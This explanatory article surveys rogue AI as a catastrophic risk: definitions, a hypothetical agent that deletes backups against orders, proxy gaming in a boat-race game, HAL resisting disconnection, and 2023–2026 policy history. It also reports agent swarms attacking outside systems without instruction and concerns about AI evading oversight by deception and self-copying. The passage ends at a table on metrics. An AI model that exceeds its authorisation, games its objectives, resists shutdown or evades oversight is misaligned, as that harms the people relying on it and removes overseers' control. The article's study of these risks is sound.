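# Rogue AI as a public threat, and how it compares with nuclear war, cyber attack and other catastrophic risks

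## What do rogue AI, emergence and catastrophic risk mean?

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that causes harm by pursuing, without authorisation, goals its operators did not intend. The term usually refers to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, for instance on computers and networks. A program that only answers questions has fewer ways to cause harm without a person acting on its answers. Since 2023, politicians, scientists and company heads have listed rogue AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Other researchers doubt that it belongs there, and some regard it as a distraction from harms that AI already causes. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same words in different senses.

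### Rogue AI

In the May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio formally defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could act in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Because the definition concerns what a system could do, a system can meet it before it has hurt anyone. The potential harm must be very large, so an agent that could ruin only one company would not qualify. The definition applies whether or not a person intended the harm. Bengio includes a system that somebody builds on purpose to kill people, which in the narrower sense given above is misuse, the harm a person does with an AI system as a tool.

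Bengio argues that such a system is possible. Human brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle reach human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then generally overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool its copies' experience and read far more than anyone can. Engineers already know how to train systems towards goals by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Somebody could therefore build a superintelligent system with goals of its own, and it would meet the definition unless those goals guaranteed that it avoided harm to humanity. Bengio also considers the objection that engineers may learn to align such systems with human needs. He replies that nobody yet knows how, and that a large gap in power could magnify even a slight mismatch. The argument gives a reason for caution but no probability that a rogue AI will be built, and Bengio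 himself says it shows only that somebody could build one.

Bengio describes several ways a rogue AI could arise. Someone who wants to commit mass killing might build one. A system might also adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal. For example, a system asked to fix climate change might design a virus that decimates the human population, because people are the main obstacle. Or competition between companies and between armies might favor increasingly autonomous systems, until survival became some system's dominant goal. In 2023 he wrote that no such AI system existed and that the language models of the time had little or no agency. Two years later, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) discussed self-preservation and deception in AI agents and proposed using systems without goals of their own to monitor those agents.

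Rogue AI is only one of the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the field into four by cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause, as when terrorists use AI to design a pathogen.
- An AI race has a structural cause: competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems although this is in nobody's interest.
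- Organisational risks are accidental, and include leaks and failures of safety culture of the kind that preceded the Challenger disaster.
- Rogue AIs, "systems that pursue goals against our interests", have an internal cause, which lies in the system itself.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" treats only rogue AI as unique to the technology, since many dangerous industries have enemies, rivals and accidents. It also describes the mechanisms behind rogue AI as more speculative than those behind the other risks. The best-documented mechanism is proxy gaming, in which a system meets the measurable goal it was given but not the one its designers intended. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The AI found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it scored higher than an ordinary run of the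 course would have, without finishing the race.

The four categories overlap, most awkwardly in the use of the word "rogue". A month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project turned the model into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but could do little else. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat ChaosGPT as an early rogue AI, yet they discuss it under malicious use because its makers chose the aim. So "rogue" sometimes describes how a system behaves and sometimes where its aim came from. The difference matters in practice because screening customers may stop a malicious user but does nothing about an aim that the system develops itself.

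### One deletion, told three ways

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A company gives an AI agent permission to manage its file storage and delete files. On Sunday night the agent deletes every backup. On Monday a disk fails and the company loses three years of records. Each version of the case has the same agent, permissions, commands and loss.

Suppose a dismissed administrator still has a working password and, out of spite, orders the agent to delete the company's backups. This is misuse, because he intends the loss and uses the agent to cause it.

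Suppose instead that a clerk means to delete some old test copies but types the wrong directory name, and the agent carries out the order as typed. This is an accident, because nobody wanted the loss and the agent's aim of deleting those files came from the clerk's mistake.

Now suppose a manager tells the agent to bring the storage bill under a fixed ceiling and to leave the backups alone. The agent finds no other way to get under the ceiling, so it deletes the backups. Here the agent is rogue, because no person gave it the aim of deleting them. It formed that aim itself as a step towards a legitimate goal, despite an explicit instruction not to touch the backups.

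None of this requires the machine to be malicious or aware. An "aim" here is the outcome that a system's actions reliably serve. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) argues that the same is true of far larger disasters, where the system must be competent enough to make and carry out plans but need not intend anything.

Rogue AI is harder to distinguish from accident than either is from misuse. If the manager had simply ordered the bill cut, without the warning about the backups, one engineer would blame a careless instruction and call the deletion an accident, while another would call it proxy gaming and a small case of rogue behaviour. Both have a point under Chin's scheme, which separates intent (whether anyone meant the harm) from entity (whether the harm started with a person, an AI or some mixture). An event can therefore be unintended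 by every person involved and still originate with the AI. The narrow definition of rogue AI depends on whether the action was authorised, and a vague order leaves that unclear.

Policy documents often refer instead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It comes in degrees, and Chin distinguishes sudden loss from gradual loss. The company with the deleted backups has a rogue agent, but it has not lost control of the agent if someone can still switch it off.

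### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that appears in a system but not in its individual parts, and that nobody deliberately built into it. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway even though every car in it is driving forwards.

Such behaviour is not necessarily harmful or against anyone's orders. On 6 May 2010 the leading American stock indices fell abruptly and rebounded within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. Chin, who uses this "Flash Crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control, reports that investigators traced it to one very large order for stock-index contracts and the subsequent selling by high-speed trading algorithms. The crash was emergent because it came from the interaction of many programs and no one had designed it. But nothing in that account suggests that any program pursued a goal its owner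 had not chosen, so none was rogue.

An AI can also go rogue without emergent behaviour. Suppose a programmer writes the storage agent's objective as a single line that rewards only free disk space, and the agent deletes the backups against the company's orders. The agent has gone rogue, but its behaviour isn't emergent, because an inspector could find the cause in one part of the system. ChaosGPT is a clearer example, if one accepts the wider use of "rogue", because its instructions included its destructive aim. In research on the "emergent abilities" of language models, "emergent" refers more narrowly to skills that are said to be absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller ones.

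### Frames

Two reporters could get every fact right in the rogue version of the backup story and still leave their readers with opposite ideas of what went wrong. Communication scholars explain this with the concept of a frame, a way of describing an issue that selects a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that whoever frames an issue picks out some parts of it and makes them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience.

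In his view, a frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was American news during the cold war. Reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and many sentences do none of these things.

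Applied to the deleted backups, the functions come out quite differently under two frames.

| Function | Rogue AI frame | Management frame |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | An agent overrode its operators | A company lost records in its care |
| Diagnose the cause | An aim that arose inside the system | A manager who let an agent delete the only copies |
| Make a moral judgement | The developer sold a system it could not control | The company was careless |
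| Suggest a remedy | Limits on autonomy, tests before release | Offline copies, narrower permissions |

Both columns fit the facts. They differ mostly in what they omit, and Entman held that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. He also reported the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame can have great power once it is built into a common term, because anyone who then uses different words risks sounding odd or not being understood. "Rogue AI" is such a term. A speaker who uses it places the cause in the machine and judges the machine before offering any evidence. The term can still be right, since in some cases the cause really is in the machine. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to affect readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

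### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously damage human well-being worldwide. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, lists general artificial intelligence among these risks, along with nuclear war, biological weapons and global warming. Seth Baum's 2009 review of the book puts the editors' threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Other writers use different thresholds. Chin's is several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political order.

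Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential to develop in a desirable way. Extinction is one of the paper's four classes of existential risk. The others are a civilisation that never reaches technological maturity, one that reaches it in a dismally flawed form, and one that reaches it in a good form but is later ruined.

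A rogue AI that disabled hospitals and power grids on several continents and killed 10 million people would cause a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent might kill far fewer people and still count as an existential catastrophe, though it would be a case of misuse rather than rogue AI.

Philosophers care about the boundary because of a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could have descendants for a billion years. Bostrom's version of the argument assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs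 and whether or not the person already exists. Readers who give less weight to people who may never be born will find the difference between the wars much smaller. The definition of existential catastrophe is also unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves asks, among other things, whether to judge such a catastrophe by how events turn out or by how the prospects looked beforehand.

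### Risk as probability times consequence

Size alone does not settle how seriously to take a danger. In the usual definition, which Baum repeats, risk is the product of probability and magnitude:

risk = probability × consequence

The result is an expected loss, the average that would build up over a very long run of years. With invented figures:

- Rare disaster: 1 in 1,000 per year × 1,000,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths per year
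- Common accident: 1 in 2 per year × 2,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths per year

The rare disaster and the common accident have equal expected losses, but in most decades the disaster would kill nobody. Officials could learn how often the accident happens by counting, but they would have to rely on models and judgement to estimate the chance of the disaster. They would rely most on judgement for something that has never happened, such as an AI takeover.

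Bostrom describes how the chance of a mistake in an analysis can matter more than the very small probability it estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the true yearly chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on two guesses about a mistake that nobody has found.

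The size of the consequence can also dominate the calculation. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. With a consequence that large, multiplying it by almost any probability one might assign gives an enormous result. The formula then does little to separate well-founded worries from poorly founded ones, and the dispute depends on the evidence for the probability and on whether unborn people count as much as people alive today.

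People do not reliably follow the formula. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people. 72% of subjects chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Only 22% chose the certain option when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. The expected toll is 400 deaths under every option in both wordings.

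## How did rogue AI come to be named beside nuclear war and pandemics?

Writers imagined machines turning on their makers decades before engineers could have built any. A few scientists warned of this in technical terms in the 1960s, and around 2000 others began to list it with weapons of mass destruction and engineered disease. Company heads and governments took up the comparison in 2023. The fears and the proposed responses changed several times over this period.

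### Fiction and the first technical warnings

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh. A factory sells them as labourers and soldiers until they rise up and kill every human being but one. Near the end, the company's commercial director says nobody stopped production in time because the managers were only following demand.

The computer HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), comes closer to what researchers now mean by rogue AI. HAL runs a spacecraft. It kills most of the crew and resists disconnection because it considers the mission too important for the astronauts to endanger. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL breaks down because it has conflicting instructions to report truthfully and to hide the purpose of the voyage.

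Two films of the 1980s linked rogue computers with nuclear war. In *WarGames* (1983) a teenager breaks into an American military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer tries to launch real missiles. In *The Terminator* (1984) a defence network called Skynet comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Nuclear war is the machine's weapon in these stories, so audiences had no reason to compare the two dangers. *WarGames* also influenced policy. Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his most senior general whether such a thing could happen, and the journalist Fred Kaplan, in *Dark Territory* (2016), traces a 1984 presidential directive on computer security to that question. The directive dealt with human intruders, not disobedient machines.

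Some scientists took the fiction seriously. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should expect "machines to take control", and he pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for a picture of how this might happen. The AI researcher David Krueger later quoted Turing's phrase in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) in response to colleagues who played down the danger.

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described how a machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the goal it was given. His article in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", began from a draughts-playing program that had learned to beat its programmer. Wiener then imagined an army that trained a similar machine on war games and let it decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machine would pursue victory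 as the rules of the game defined it. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country, and people might be too slow to intervene. This is an example of proxy gaming. Wiener's remedy was for the makers to be quite sure they had given the machine the purpose they actually desired.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, added the idea of runaway improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,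 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he was not an alarmist when he wrote it. The only remedy he offered was the condition that the machine be docile. He thought it curious that people so seldom discussed this condition outside science fiction, and he later advised Kubrick on *2001*. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a private 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" in that claim should be replaced by "extinction".

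### A place on the list

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the comparison with weapons of mass destruction to a wide readership in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. He observed that a bomb explodes only once, while robots and engineered organisms might copy themselves. Building a bomb had also taken rare materials and a large state programme, while small groups might use the new technologies with little more than knowledge. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

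In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom ranked sudden ways the world could end, roughly by how probable he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear holocaust second, and a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, just ahead of an engineered disease. He gave the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom offered the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He recommended speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, rather than the relinquishment Joy had proposed.

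The 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* included a chapter on AI by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it might have another use for the material they are made of, and he called for research on friendly AI before anyone built powerful AI. His case rested on argument and thought experiments, while the chapters on nuclear war and plagues could draw on real arsenals and past deaths.

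In 2014 famous people repeated the argument. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race". In August Elon Musk, head of the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon and favoured some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. Neither man said how likely the outcome was. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, responded in 2015 that he worried about killer robots no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

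### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Bengio and Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. The signatories feared propaganda, job losses and the loss of control of civilisation. They cited precedents from biology, such as human cloning and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but did not compare AI with nuclear war.

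Officials did not yet take the most extreme worry about AI seriously. Krueger recounts that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. Krueger thought it was not crazy. He proposed that researchers state their concern in a single sentence, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, took up the idea.

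The Center released the sentence on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for keeping the text so short. Experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks while so many other AI risks were under discussion, and a succinct text might help them do so. It would also create common knowledge of how many people took the danger seriously. Holo's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* recounts a *New York Times* interview in which the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave a third reason, which was to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Unlike the earlier pause letter, the statement contained no date, threshold or demand that readers could dispute.

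The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the AI extinction statement, although they had a good deal to lose from a pause in AI development. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, also signed. So did specialists in older dangers, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons; and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter. Signatories in China included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta had signed.

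Hendrycks used the two comparisons to make different points. He said in the release that people needed to have the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed, and that AI deserved "the same level of effort" as the world had since put into cooperating to reduce nuclear risk. Pandemics, he said, "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and he wanted guardrails and institutions in place before AI caught the world off guard in the same way. Neither point depends on AI being as likely to kill people as a pandemic or nuclear war.

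The sentence itself compares priorities, so a signatory could think extinction by AI much less probable than nuclear war and still agree that governments ought to work on both. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's own release went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and CBS News likewise told its readers of a risk "on the scale of nuclear war or pandemics". Readers who learned of the statement from headlines therefore saw a stronger claim than the signatories had endorsed. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people took the danger seriously, but little evidence of how large any of them thought it was.

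The text also leaves open how AI would cause extinction. When CBS asked, Hendrycks gave two examples, in which malicious actors use AI to design bioweapons or deliberately release a rogue AI. Loss of control, the main subject of Wiener and Good, was only one of the dangers a signatory might have had in mind. Hendrycks added elsewhere that societies can manage several risks at once and need not choose between present and future harms. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC the Center had acted because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

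The statement set a priority but proposed no remedy. Eight days earlier, three leaders of OpenAI had suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. Jean-Pierre, asked about the statement two months after the laughter, replied that to seize the opportunities of AI "we must first mitigate its risks".

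### Bletchley

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak quoted the sentence in full. He called a loss of control over superintelligence extreme and very unlikely, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. A week later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They recognised that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through intentional misuse or unintended problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The wording no longer mentioned extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. The governments undertook to study the risks together and to build policies suited to each country,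 but did not agree to a moratorium or an inspectorate. Still, China and the United States had both signed an account of the danger that included AI escaping human intentions as well as its misuse.

Ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific, and came close to describing a rogue AI. They wrote of systems that might evade human oversight through deception, or copy and adapt themselves without human approval.

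### From safety to security

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit". The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing over safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. A British spokesperson complained that the statement did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security.

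Days later the British government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, founded around the time of the Bletchley summit, to the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change and that its new focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. In June the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

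The British institute kept studying loss of control after its name changed. In Entman's terms, though, "safety" and "security" suggest different causes. Security ordinarily means protection from an enemy, while safety also covers faults in a machine that nobody is attacking. An official who spoke only of security could keep warning about AI-designed pathogens but would have no reason to mention a rogue system.

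Campaigners moved the other way in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing it. Unlike the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter, the ban had no end date. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement listed extinction among its concerns, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security, and made no comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which called the signatories a bipartisan coalition. They included Bengio, Hinton, the American political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the one-sentence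 statement of 2023, did not sign this one.

### The argument over pace in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, at the start of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes its warning of a "real danger" and reports that he meant damage to civilisation as a whole. Amodei also criticised earlier campaigners for "doomerism", and for using the language of religion and science fiction to demand extreme action without the evidence for it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a straw man and an attack on people for speaking plainly. Both men think AI might kill everyone, but they disagree about whether it helps to say so bluntly.

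The American government continued to discuss AI in terms of security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, credits the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The administration still held some models back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials found similar capabilities in it.

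On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison later put the figure at 1,324. He lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. They were treating Good's intelligence explosion as a policy problem, and thought society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

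The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the mechanisms ready for later use. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found no call for a stop or a pause. They were cautious because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that increasingly expected to need a slowdown but could not risk slowing down alone. Čapek's factory managers were in the same position, though some of the laboratories' managers had now signed a letter about it.

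The warnings became stronger in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which ranks AI above nuclear war. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* contrasted his remark with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing sceptic, who thought an AI doomsday much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios also noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of human control.

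A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive published a longer argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was now speeding up the development of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the scale could grow from there. This disaster is smaller than the extinction people warned of in 2023, but the claim includes a time frame, so events can test it.

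Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He modelled the first step on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He said a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to learn much from. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he wanted to keep restrictions on chip sales to China during the slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when it proposed slowing down.

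Amodei needed help from the American and Chinese governments, but neither was receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. He likens the quarrel to Oppenheimer's with President Truman. The comparison is a little generous to the companies, because Oppenheimer was not competing with other laboratories for customers. On 23 September, the Associated Press reported, Altman and Amodei took their warning to the UN Security Council, which deals with threats to international peace.

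### "Super intelligence" and the accord

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington that week. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that both presidents had adopted the new term. In its own statement, China referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the *Express Tribune*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

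On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that officials had 60 days to propose a definition. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes his explanation: "the word super is the best word of all". Bostrom and the campaigners of 2025 had used "superintelligence" for a future machine that might escape human control. The order made it the official American name for a technology already in use, in which Trump meant to beat China.

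The same day, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The dangers they listed were cyber attacks and biological and chemical threats. They also promised to ensure that models do not hack or gain access to technical systems "in unintended ways". This last promise covers rogue behaviour, though it appears as one item in a set of corporate controls.

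Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to write its terms into law over time. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That summary is fair about enforcement, but it omits the outside auditors, who resemble the evaluators Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier.

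In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to ask for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without people. He still opposed a halt, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also objected to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers' and governments' choices change the odds.

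Amodei called the new channel between Washington and Beijing a hotline, the word used for the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its purpose in similar terms, saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and share methods of testing models before release, while continuing to compete. The next meeting was planned for Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

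## How did emergence become a word of warning?

In physics and biology, "emergence" is a neutral word. AI researchers later borrowed the account of it that Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave in *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that knowing these laws is enough to reconstruct the world from them. He wrote that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as the search for the laws.

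Anderson began with small molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A heavier molecule of the same shape does so at a tenth of that rate, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. All three obey the same laws, but they behave differently because of their size. He also discussed superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electric current without resistance. Physicists had known the necessary laws for 30 years before anyone used them to explain it. It took that long because the calculation was difficult, but that difficulty did not make superconductors dangerous or hard to control.

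### Abilities that appear with scale

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which performance did not improve smoothly. Citing Anderson, they called such abilities emergent and wrote that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

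Arithmetic was one cited example of emergence. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump at 68 billion. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the design change that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

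Wei and colleagues compared a large model with a small one, rather than a whole with its parts as Anderson had, and made unpredictability part of the idea of emergence. They did not claim that each ability requires a model of a fixed size. For example, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger models had not, possibly because Google had trained it on better data.

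They also wrote that risks could emerge as abilities had. They reported no cases, but suggested that future models might, for example, have hidden triggers for bad behaviour or deceive people inadvertently. Once developers could not predict what a larger model would do, policy researchers had reason to worry. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this governance concern to papers from 2022 and notes that it is greater if the unforeseen abilities include deception. By March 2023 the word "emergent" was in the pause letter, whose signatories wanted to step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

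### The choice of metric

Later in 2023, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring, which had made smooth improvement look sudden.

Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and scores a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent of one another, then:

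chance that all ten digits are right = *p*¹⁰

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

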